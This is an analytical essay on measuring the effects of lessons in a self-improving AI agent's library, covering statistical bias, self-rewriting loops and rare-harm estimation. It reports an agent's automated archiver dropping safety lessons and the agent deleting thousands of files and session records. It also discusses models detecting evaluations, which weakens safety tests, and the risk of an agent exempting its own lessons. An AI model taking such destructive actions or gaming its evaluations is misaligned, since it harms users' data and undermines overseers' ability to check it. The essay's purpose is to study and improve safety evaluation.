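The agent can estimate τ from its own data, because the variance of the measured effects should be τ² + σ². If the 150 measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.058, their variance is 0.0034, and subtracting 0.0025 for noise leaves 0.0009 for τ². This estimate is rough, and lowering or raising it by one standard error changes the shrunken value of the +0.20 lesson to +0.03 or +0.07.

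The calculation also assumes that chance is the only source of error. Confounding can also spread out the lifts, and the formula would treat that spread as real differences between lessons. Shrinkage therefore works much better on effects measured by randomly withholding lessons than on lifts from an ordinary log.

### Testing many lessons at once

Out of 150 useless lessons, a significance test at the 5% level would flag about 7.5, half as helpful and half as harmful. Bob's 31 significantly helpful lessons out of 144 are far more than chance would produce, though confounding can also make lifts significant.

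The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 150 tests, each lesson needs a p-value below 0.00033, which means a measured effect of about 0.18 at a standard error of 0.05. Holm's procedure gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/150, the next with 0.05/149, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

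An agent can usually tolerate a few useless lessons among those it promotes, so it can use a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. For a limit of 10%, the agent sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.10 × k/150, and accepts the first k lessons. If ten lessons pass, the cutoff for the tenth is 0.0067, or 20 times the Bonferroni cutoff. Even so, in the library with true effects spread by 0.03, the procedure would often accept no lessons after ten days.

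These corrections assume one test per lesson, but an agent that automatically updates its library tests each lesson repeatedly as the log grows. If it tests a useless lesson after each of ten equal batches of data, the lesson has a 19% chance of reaching 5% significance at least once. Bob's rule, which archives any lesson with a negative lift and a p-value below 0.10, has the same problem because it tests the lessons again each time it runs.

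A lesson that fails these tests may still be worth keeping. A useless lesson takes up a little space in the prompt, while archiving a useful one loses its whole effect. It makes more sense to keep a lesson when its shrunken effect exceeds the value of the space it occupies. Archiving a lesson also stops data collection on it, so a bad estimate is never corrected. Archiving can be reversed, though, while deletion may be permanent.

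### How large a gain chance produces

The figure of 2.65 standard deviations assumes independent errors, but the errors of lessons that fire together are correlated. The agent can instead estimate the size of a lucky gain from its own data. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, made this estimate for 36 prompts that told a model how to recognize toxic comments. They scored each prompt by the model's accuracy on whichever group of comments it handled worst, and the best prompt scored 1.9 percentage points higher than the original.

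They then resampled the test examples 4,000 times. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain and recorded the largest difference. These averaged 2.7 points, so the winning prompt had gained less than the best of 36 equally good prompts would gain by luck. Using the same resampled examples for all the prompts preserves the correlations between them, so the method would also suit a library of lessons that fire together.

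Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran a similar check on two programs that improve an agent's text. GEPA rewrites prompts after a model reads the record of failed attempts. SkillOpt edits a file of instructions and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. The researchers took the task-by-task score differences between the original and selected text, centred them on zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of k simulated candidates. They repeated this 20,000 times. The table gives their results, in points, for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

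| | Candidates (k) | Gain during selection | Median gain by chance | 95th percentile by chance | Change on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0 points on MATH-500, but only GEPA's gain was larger than chance would easily explain, and only GEPA's carried over to new tasks. Four cases are too few to validate a cutoff. With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its selection score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but performance on new questions fell by 3.2. That run had no simulation, but it shows that even a large gain during selection can reverse on new questions.

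### When the bandit decides what to measure

A bandit adds another error because it uses early results to decide how much more data to collect on each lesson. The table adds the number of firings to the earlier example, in which the agent drops a lesson if its first session fails and otherwise shows it once more.

| First session | Second session | Probability | Firings | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
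| Failure | None | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Success | Failure | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Success | Success | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

The average record is 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the error:

bias = −(covariance of the recorded rate and the number of firings) / (average number of firings)

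Here the covariance is 0.1875 and the average number of firings is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. The pooled success rate is still correct, since a hundred such lessons would produce about 150 firings and 75 successes, a rate of 0.5. The error appears only when the agent calculates a separate average for each lesson, which a ranking requires.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that many bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling, underestimate the arms' mean rewards on average. In their simplest example, the algorithm tries two arms once each, then pulls the better performer again, with ties going to the first arm. If the arms' success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the bias in the first arm's estimate is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. With μ₁ = 0.5, the bias is −0.125, as in the table, if the second arm always succeeds, and −0.06 if it succeeds half the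 time.

Shin and colleagues found that stopping and choosing instead bias estimates upward. If the agent tests a lesson until its first success and then stops, a lesson with a true success rate of 0.5 will have an observed rate of 0.69 on average. Promoting a lesson as soon as its score crosses a threshold, or picking the lesson with the highest score, has a similar effect. A library's scores can therefore be too low in general but too high for the lessons it promotes.

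The Beta posterior reduces the problem. After one failure, a lesson that starts at Beta(1, 1) has a posterior mean of 1/3, while its recorded success rate is 0. In the example above, the posterior mean averages 0.48.

Weighting by propensities can remove the bias, but individual estimates can then be far off. No weighting can help if the agent drops the lesson completely after a failure, because the propensity is then zero. Suppose the agent instead shows the lesson again with probability 0.1 after a failure. The inverse-propensity estimate now averages exactly 0.5. But if the lesson fails, reappears and then succeeds, that success counts ten times, and the estimated success rate is 500%. This happens in only 2.5% of cases, but the average is correct only because those cases are included.

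*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) reduces such extremes by giving less weight to sessions with a low propensity. In this example, weights proportional to the propensity would lower the highest estimate from 5 to 1, but the average would fall to 0.40, so most of the bias would return. Hadad and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, the bias disappears as the data grow and ordinary confidence intervals become valid. This holds only if the propensities are known and above zero and the lesson keeps receiving enough sessions. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) estimates a policy's gain over a randomized baseline instead of its total value, which makes the estimate more stable.

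### Rewrites that score better by luck

The winner's curse can build up when an agent repeatedly rewrites its own instructions, because each accepted rewrite becomes the standard for the next. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied this with small Qwen models that began with a one-sentence instruction. In each of 20 generations, the model received the current instruction and four failures and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, reused in every generation, and kept the best version if it scored higher than the current instruction (greedy acceptance).

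The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. In some exploratory runs, they scored every proposed version on such items. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later versions improved on the instruction they would replace. When the loop used 16 items to choose a winner, the winner's true advantage over the average version in its generation was only 1% to 51% of the advantage measured on those items.

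Hu and Tang's preregistered main study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each acceptance rule. The final instruction's score exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items. On Banking77 with 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The study also tested three stricter acceptance rules:

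- A McNemar test looks only at items where exactly one of the two instructions succeeds, and accepts the new one if it wins significantly more of them.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best version on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- The Bayes gate shrinks the measured gains, using the effects of rewrites in earlier pilot runs, and accepts the best version if its shrunken gain is positive.

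If the measurement errors are independent, the Bayes rule accepts a proposed change when its measured gain is above −μe²/s². Here μ is the average effect of a proposed change, s is the spread of these effects, and e is the measurement error. If the invented agent's new lessons did harm on average, with μ = −0.01, s = 0.03 and e = 0.05, a lesson would need a measured gain of at least 0.028 to be accepted.

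The table shows the change in true accuracy over whole runs, in percentage points. The model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Rule and number of items | TREC, 1.5B | TREC, 7B | Banking77, 1.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 16 | +13.7 | +14.0 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| McNemar, 16 | +6.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm, 16 | +15.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Bayes gate, 16 | +12.4 | +11.5 | +0.5 | −4.3 |
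| Greedy, 256 | +24.2 | +20.4 | −0.5 | +3.1 |

None of the stricter rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. Across all four settings with 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Using more selection items helped on TREC but required 16 times as many evaluations.

The Bayes gate did beat greedy acceptance in single decisions on fresh items, so something about the whole runs must have cancelled its advantage. Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism called lock-in. If the current instruction's score is 13 points too high, a new version without similar luck has to be 13 points better just to tie. Greedy acceptance on reused items may therefore already be strict. With 16 items, accepted rewrites of an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 predicted by a model that assumes fresh items.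 This fits lock-in, but the experiment did not isolate it as the cause.

The overstatement also appeared with a newer model. When Qwen3.5-4B began with a competent instruction and 16 selection items, its scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while true accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. When GEPA was restarted from its own best program with 16 items, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and current instructions on items that never affect selection. With 64 such items, the average bias disappeared and the typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

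All these experiments replaced a complete instruction, whereas one bad lesson in the invented library affects only the 5% of sessions where it is triggered. The library's live sessions also involve new tasks. Reusing tasks becomes a problem when the agent tests every proposed lesson on the same set of old ones.

### False commits and final accuracy

A stricter acceptance rule looks much better in *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), which treats each decision as a betting game. The test compares the old and new instructions on the same items and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the new instruction for each remaining item, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. It accepts the new instruction when the wealth reaches 20.

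If the new instruction is no better, the game is at best fair, and the expected wealth never exceeds 1. The probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the agent checks and whenever it stops. But this limit applies to each proposed change separately, so an agent that tests hundreds of bad ones may still accept some.

ZayxShawn first planted a harmful sentence in the prompts of small Qwen models, so that the proposed edit that removed it would bring a large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no true improvement. PACE accepted only the removal. In a second test, no large gain was available, and random sampling made the models' answers vary. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of which brought no true improvement, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one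 change per run.

The two papers differ largely because the improvements available to their loops differed in size. Removing the planted sentence raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points, which a betting test can detect within a few items. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs, much of the progress came from a series of smaller gains. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, and that margin is rare with only 16 items. When Hu and Tang tested single decisions with 16 items, greedy acceptance lost an average of 0.47 points, while PACE gained only 0.02. In exploratory TREC runs, a related betting test accepted nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points.

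The noise was probably different too. Hu and Tang's loop stored each instruction's answers, so a lucky score persisted and made later changes harder to accept. PACE's procedure re-evaluates the current instruction for each comparison. When answers vary from run to run, the current instruction doesn't keep a lucky score, but the next candidate gets another chance to win by luck.

The number of false changes is also a poor measure of the damage they do. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. With 2,000 evaluation items, greedy acceptance made about 390 changes over 30 runs, 75 of them false. A rule that tested each change at the 5% level, as PACE does, made four false changes, but its final improvement was 6.5 points, against 7.0 for greedy acceptance.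 A Bonferroni correction over all possible tests eliminated false changes but reduced the improvement to 2.4 points.

Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, made no false changes and improved the program by 7.0 points. It tells the proposing model only which change the loop accepted, if any, and not the scores, so the proposals can depend on the evaluation items only through the history of decisions. REUSE divides a 5% error budget among all possible histories, which keeps the probability of any false change in the whole run to at most 5%. The first round gets a budget of 0.0016 per candidate, about 50 times as much as under Bonferroni, and later rounds get far less. This suits a loop whose largest improvements come early, but it requires far more evaluation items than most agents have.

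Greedy acceptance with a larger selection set may therefore work well if the goal is the highest average performance. PACE makes more sense if each change has its own drawback, such as needing human review, or if the worst changes are much worse than the average one.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Many agents write a lesson after a single failure, but sound decisions sometimes fail, so a lesson can be the product of chance before the agent has measured its effect. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such lessons influence the next decision, using 256 invented tasks. Each task had two interchangeable tools and a log of several hundred earlier runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

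In the main case, a scripted run used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the full log and the result of the failed run, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

The lesson had an effect only when combined with a recent failure. When the same lesson appeared after a successful run, sessions chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Most of the effect came from tasks with no note in the logs that failures were independent. In those tasks, switching tools after a failure is partly reasonable, because the tool might have broken. Sessions rarely chose the worse tool again after it succeeded by luck (0.4%).

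Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The study measured only which tool the models chose, without running the tools, and it doesn't show how often real agents face this situation. But the models could check the lesson against the full log, which many agents wouldn't have.

A bandit would be unlikely to find such a lesson. In runs that follow a failure, choosing the worse tool 11 percentage points more often lowers the success rate by about 0.03. Only about 13% of runs with the better tool follow a failure, so the average loss is about 0.004. A randomized test in the invented agent would take more than a century to detect a loss that small.

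Changing how the agent writes lessons is therefore better. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given the information the agent had at the time. This lowered the rate of wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same writing instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the model to answer that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, whose rate was 16.9% originally, 18.4% with the first change and 15.2% with the second.

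## Lessons that prevent rare harms

A lesson that prevents rare damage can score badly even when it works well. Suppose a lesson in the invented library tells the agent to list the files a command would delete before running it. Of the sessions that match the lesson, 2% would destroy something important without it, and only 1% would with it. The lesson prevents damage in one matching session out of 100. In the other 99 it only adds a step, so the log contains many slightly longer sessions and little sign of the benefit.

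A clean record is also weak evidence that the danger has gone. If each session does harm with probability p, the probability of n harmless sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. After 60 harmless sessions, the true rate could still be 3/60, or 5%. The limit shrinks slowly, even in very large evaluations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of language models on school mathematics, reports an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million for models that had no failures in a million trials. The constant is 5.3 instead of 3 because the study used a stricter 99% interval.

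Harmless sessions are evidence that the agent no longer needs a lesson only if they ran without it. Sessions that had the lesson in the prompt may have been harmless because the lesson worked.

### Five years for one lesson

Randomly withholding the lesson would measure its effect on harm, if the agent could afford the damage. For two rates p₀ and p₁, a test with 80% power at the 5% significance level needs this many sessions in each group:

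n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

To detect a fall in the rate of harmful sessions from 2% to 1%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300, eligible sessions. If the lesson fires in 5% of sessions, the agent has to run 92,500 sessions to collect the 4,600 or so that the two groups need, which takes five years. The group without the lesson would have about 46 harmful sessions, and the lesson would have prevented 23 of them.

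A blended reward makes the effect even harder to detect. Suppose harm has a weight of 0.25 in the reward, and a session's harm score is 1 if nothing broke and 0 if something did. A lesson that raises the average harm score by 0.01 then raises the average reward by only 0.0025.

| What the test compares | Effect | Sessions per group | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falling from 2% to 1% | 0.01 | 2,300 | 5 years |
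| Harm falling from 0.2% to 0.1% | 0.001 | 23,500 | 51 years |
| Blended reward, harm falling from 2% to 1% | 0.0025 | 156,800 | 343 years |

Even unlimited data might not help, because the lesson's true effect on the reward can be negative. If productivity has a weight of 0.40 and the extra step lowers it by 0.01, the reward loses 0.004 and gains only 0.0025 from preventing harm. With these weights, the worst possible harm lowers the reward as much as a drop of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 in one session's productivity score, so wiping a database would count for less than wasting one session.

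### Bob's harm grade

Before April 2026, Bob's grades covered only productivity and alignment (whether a session did the right work). Bob (2026) reports in *Teaching an AI Agent What Harm Means* that the automatic archiver was slowly removing safety lessons as a result, though the post doesn't name any that it removed. In April, Bob adopted a new reward of 0.40 × productivity + 0.35 × alignment + 0.25 × harm, where a high harm score means little damage. Each lesson also declares which of the three scores it is meant to improve, and the comparison of sessions with and without the lesson uses that score instead of the combined reward.

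To find out what harm looked like, Bob searched 90 days of journals, code history and GitHub activity, and found 30 incidents:

| Type | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Commits that somebody had to undo | 10 |
| Complaints from a person | 6 |
| Commits that broke the automatic build | 5 |
| Abandoned feature branches | 4 |
| Faults that went unnoticed for days | 3 |
| Unauthorized changes to other people's projects | 2 |

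About 80% of the harms on the list were discovered within 24 hours, although slow-moving harms were less likely to be listed. In *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026), for example, one commit reduced 248 lines of strategic notes to a single bullet point, and nobody noticed for hours. A grader that scored the session when it ended would not have detected the loss.

Bob has reported 40 or more sessions a day, so 30 incidents in 90 days is at most about one in 120 sessions. If a lesson fires in 5% of sessions and halves this rate of harm, a conventional controlled test of it would take about 15 years, rather than the months per lesson that Bob estimated.

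Attributing harm to a session proved harder than detecting it. If the build is already broken when a second faulty commit arrives, it's impossible to tell from the log whether that commit would have broken it too. Bob's detector therefore groups consecutive build failures and attributes each group to its first commit. It found all four known build breaks available for checking, but it raised 338 alarms. Bob attributes most of the others to unreliable tests and temporary infrastructure problems. A lesson that prevented two of the four real breaks would have lowered the count only to 336, while such a count varies by about 18 by chance. Bob sensibly kept this detector out of the live scores, which rely on a simpler detector that looks for reverted commits.

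The new scoring rated four productivity lessons lower than the old scoring did, changing their status from "promote" to "keep". This doesn't support Bob's claim that it saved them from being archived. A safety gate held back 17 other changes until somebody explicitly enabled the new scoring. Bob explains that without the gate, the new scoring could have archived safety lessons that only the blended score was keeping active.

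Three days later, Bob (2026) switched the clearest safety lessons to the harm score. *Your Agent Learns Habits from Trajectories, Not Just Prompts* lists three, including one about imagining what could go wrong before a risky action. Two others got both harm and productivity as targets, including one about a setting that can send unfinished work to the main branch. Bob didn't relabel every lesson that mentions danger. The deletion-discipline lesson, for example, still targets productivity because it is about clearing out stale code.

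Bob argues for the switch by saying, "You don't judge a seatbelt by lap time." He is right, and a separate harm score stops the archiver from penalizing a safety lesson for its extra step. But harm is still just as rare, so the test still takes five years.

It also doesn't remove confounding. If a lesson fires in risky sessions and cuts their harm rate from 4% to 2%, while harm occurs in 0.5% of other sessions, its lift on the harm score is −0.015. The lesson would therefore appear harmful in the archiver's data even though it prevents harm.

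The measured effect shrinks further when incidents can't be traced to a session. *170 Incidents Later*, a 19 April report on the same agent, counts 170 incidents after Bob had added softer signals such as rejected social media posts. Bob could trace only 19 of them, or 11%, to a session. If sessions with untraced incidents count as harmless, a fall in the harm rate from 2% to 1% looks like a fall from 0.22% to 0.11%, and the test takes 47 years instead of five.

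The added detectors are also biased. One of them records an incident whenever Bob writes a new lesson that targets harm, so an agent that writes more safety lessons appears to do more damage. Reports from Erik, who oversees Bob, over-represent infrastructure failures. He flagged 73% of those but only 13% of incidents caused by the model's behaviour.

Classifying harm more finely helps somewhat. *Not All Harm Is the Same* divides harm into seven categories and points out that a lesson against destructive commands may look useless because it has no effect on other kinds of harm. Suppose 2% of sessions do harm, 0.3% do the kind of harm a lesson addresses, and the lesson halves that kind. A test that counts all harm needs about 131,600 sessions per group, while one that counts only that kind needs 15,600. The invented agent would still need 34 years to run the smaller test.

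### Constraints instead of a weighted sum

Another option is to take harm out of the sum altogether. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate an agent's safety as

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of violations

An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs scores 0.99 on this measure. Averaging that score with others would hide the catastrophes, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint.

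Constraining the harm rate solves the problem of weights, because no gain in productivity can offset a breach. But the agent still needs data to measure that rate. By the rule of three, it needs 300 harmless firings, or 120 days, to show that harm is below 1% with a lesson in the prompt. Even then, it wouldn't know whether the lesson was responsible for the low rate.

Enforcing a rule in code avoids the need to estimate how much a lesson helps. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines customer-service agents whose tools accept any correctly formatted request, even one that policy forbids. On a set of airline tasks, 78% of the observed failures were silent and left the database in the wrong state. A check that runs before each change can block a forbidden request even when the model fails to apply the rule.

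Bob added three layers of software defence after staging 11,632 file deletions in a single commit (Bob, 2026, *When an Agent Deletes Itself*). Another accident in April, in which a cleanup script deleted 3,011 session records, led to four more. *170 Incidents Later* treats the lack of a repeat as a sign that the defences worked, but the record covered less than three weeks, or perhaps 760 sessions. At the average rate of four catastrophic deletions in roughly 4,000 sessions, there was a nearly even chance of seeing none in that time even if the defences did nothing. The better argument for the defences is that one can test directly whether they block a mass deletion.

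Once a software check reliably blocks the action, the lesson may be redundant and the agent can drop it. Code can't replace every lesson, though. It can block the cancellation of a non-refundable ticket, but it can't easily detect whether an email will embarrass a customer.

### What a prior can contribute

The agent could also start from an informed belief about a lesson instead of a flat one. The choice of prior matters a lot for rare events, and even two priors meant to be neutral can give estimates that differ by a factor of two. After 60 harmless sessions, the flat Beta(1, 1) prior gives an estimated harm rate of 1/62, or 1.6%, while Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), gives 0.5/61, or 0.8%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) use Jeffreys' prior in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* so that behaviours with zero recorded cases still get a rate above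 zero.

Developers can base a more informative prior on past incidents. Suppose they believe that the lesson about listing files prevents harm in 1% of the agent's sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. They then withhold it at random for a year, and the two groups of 456 sessions show no difference. The standard error of that difference is 0.8 points, so the shrinkage formula from the previous section lowers their estimate only from 1% to 0.72%, despite a year of deliberately accepting risk.

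The prior therefore mostly determines the decision, and the data adjust it slightly. That is acceptable if people choose the prior carefully and write down their reasons. It would be a mistake to let the agent set its own priors and then treat the posterior as a measurement.

Choosing test cases adaptively doesn't fix the estimate either. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a Beta posterior for each test prompt and always run the prompt expected to reduce overall uncertainty most. On two sets of agent tasks, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than testing every prompt equally often. On a set of harmful requests, where nearly all prompts produced the same behaviour, it helped little.

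### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than harm, so an agent can learn from them faster. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for runs in which an agent skipped a required check but reached the right result by luck. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the idea to the calls that changed data in successful runs. With an ordinary agent, 25.4% of such calls on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks lacked a required check. With PolicyGuide, which guides the agent through the whole procedure, the figures were 15.6% and 34.7%.

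If a lesson reduced the rate as much as on the airline tasks, from 25.4% to 15.6% of sessions, a test would need about 260 sessions per group. The hypothetical agent could finish that test in 210 days instead of five years.

The shorter test measures something different. A lesson that tells the agent to run a check will reduce skipped checks if the agent obeys it, even if the check never catches anything. To estimate the harm prevented, the analyst also needs the probability that a skipped check leads to harm:

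harm prevented = fall in skipped checks × harm per skipped check

If 4% of skipped checks end in harm, a fall of 9.8 percentage points in the share of sessions with a skipped check prevents harm in about 0.4% of sessions. The 4% has to come from incident records, but the same figure applies to every lesson about that check.

PolicyGuide's measure also covers only successful runs. A lesson that turns failures into successes changes which runs are measured, so the rate of near misses could rise even if the agent became more careful. An analyst who randomizes a lesson should count skipped checks in every eligible session.

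### Staging the dangerous situation

The quickest way to test such a lesson is to create the danger on purpose in an isolated copy of the environment. Suppose the lesson about listing files matters only when a delete command would match files the agent didn't intend to delete, which happens in 4% of the sessions where the lesson fires. In that situation, the agent does harm half the time without the lesson and a quarter of the time with it. Over all the sessions where the lesson fires, this gives the original harm rates of 2% and 1%.

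If every test run contains the dangerous situation, the harm rates to compare are 50% and 25%. The formula then requires 55 runs per group, or 110 in total, which the invented agent could finish in about two days. The situation arises in 4% of ordinary sessions, so multiplying the measured difference of 0.25 by 0.04 gives the effect in those sessions, 0.01. The 4% is fairly easy to estimate because dangerous situations are more common than harm. A search of 1,000 old transcripts would find about 40 of them.

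The main weakness is that a model may notice it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell test sessions from real ones. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. If an agent is careful because it suspects a test, it will do little harm with or without the lesson, so the test will understate the lesson's effect.

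Starting from real work reduces this problem. Williams and colleagues kept the beginning of each real conversation and had the new model write the next response. For coding sessions, a second model simulated the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Developers who have stored their agent's transcripts could use the same method, restarting old sessions just before a dangerous command.

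Replaying ordinary sessions without selecting dangerous ones is again limited by the rule of three. From about 700,000 real conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. The numerator is 20 instead of 3 because they assumed their audit would catch a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. Replays are also not perfectly realistic. Their simulation predicted that a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

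### Making a rare failure common

Sometimes nobody can stage the situation because the failure comes from an unlikely choice by the model. Several recent methods make such choices more likely and then correct for it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and weights each failure by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

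This is the same idea as weighting sessions by their propensities, and extreme weights cause trouble here too.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) offers an alternative for a model that extra training has made safer. In its main example, the model should write code that takes the same time to compare secret passwords whatever the input. It fails if it writes a plain comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand runs typically produce no failure, but that doesn't mean the failure rate is zero.

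Their method compares the probabilities that the models before and after the safety training give to each possible next word or word fragment. It then samples from an artificial model that reverses the change and goes beyond it. A number α measures how far, with −1 for the safer model, 0 for the original, and positive values for less safe versions. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The method treats the logarithm of the failure rate as a straight line in α:

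ln(rate at α = −1) = ln(rate at α = 4.5) − 5.5 × slope

The slope comes from how the probabilities of the 124 failed answers change with α. With a slope of 1.7, for example, the safer model's failure rate would be about 1 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of about 2.5.

In 37 of 41 tests on small coding tasks, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. Importance sampling did better when the altered model failed in the same ways as the safer one, but otherwise it could be far off. In one case, its estimate was 1.3% of the direct count.

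The method needs the word probabilities of both models, which many commercial services don't provide. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on short pieces of code from one 8-billion-parameter model. A prompt with a lesson and one without it also give two sets of word probabilities, so the method might extend to lessons, but the researchers didn't test this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need access to the model's internals, and reports estimates from it of how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

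*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each of many queries was to produce a dangerous answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast it for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts help a company decide whether a danger deserves attention, but they don't measure what one lesson contributes.

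### Exempting lessons from automatic deletion

Until someone has run a staged test, the simplest way to protect safety lessons is to exempt them from automatic deletion. Random draws don't protect them as well, because the bandit can't retry a lesson once the agent has archived it.

The objection is that exempt lessons will accumulate. If an agent wrote one after every incident, at Bob's rate of 30 in 90 days, it would add about 120 a year. If each fired in 5% of sessions, the invented agent's average prompt would grow from 7.5 lessons to 13.5 after a year. Old warnings would crowd out useful advice, and some would contradict each other. Behnam and Wang found such contradictions in the memory system Mem0. In their tests, it stored 11,651 memories without updating or deleting any, so contradictory facts accumulated.

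This justifies limiting the exemption, but not returning these lessons to a rule that can't measure their benefit. A person can grant each exemption for six months and then review it. The reviewer can merge duplicates, replace a lesson with a check in code, or narrow keywords that match too many harmless sessions. The agent's software can also count the extra steps a lesson causes, which takes far less data than measuring their effect on the reward. The agent shouldn't grant exemptions, since it could protect any lesson by calling it a safety lesson.

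### When deletion cannot be undone

The reviewer still needs a standard for deleting a lesson. Behnam and Wang derive one from the different costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a lesson would fire H more times over its useful life, and τ times before the next review. If U is its true effect per firing, deleting a good lesson loses U each of H times. Keeping a bad one loses −U only τ times, because the next review can still remove it. The agent should therefore delete the lesson only if

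H × average of max(0, U) < τ × average of max(0, −U)

where the averages run over the plausible values of U. If those values follow a normal distribution around the estimate, with standard error s, the condition depends only on z, the estimate divided by s, and on λ = H/τ:

λ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)] < φ(z) − zΦ(−z)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. Solving for z gives these thresholds:

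| λ | Delete only if the estimate is below | Threshold when s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.90 standard errors | −0.045 |
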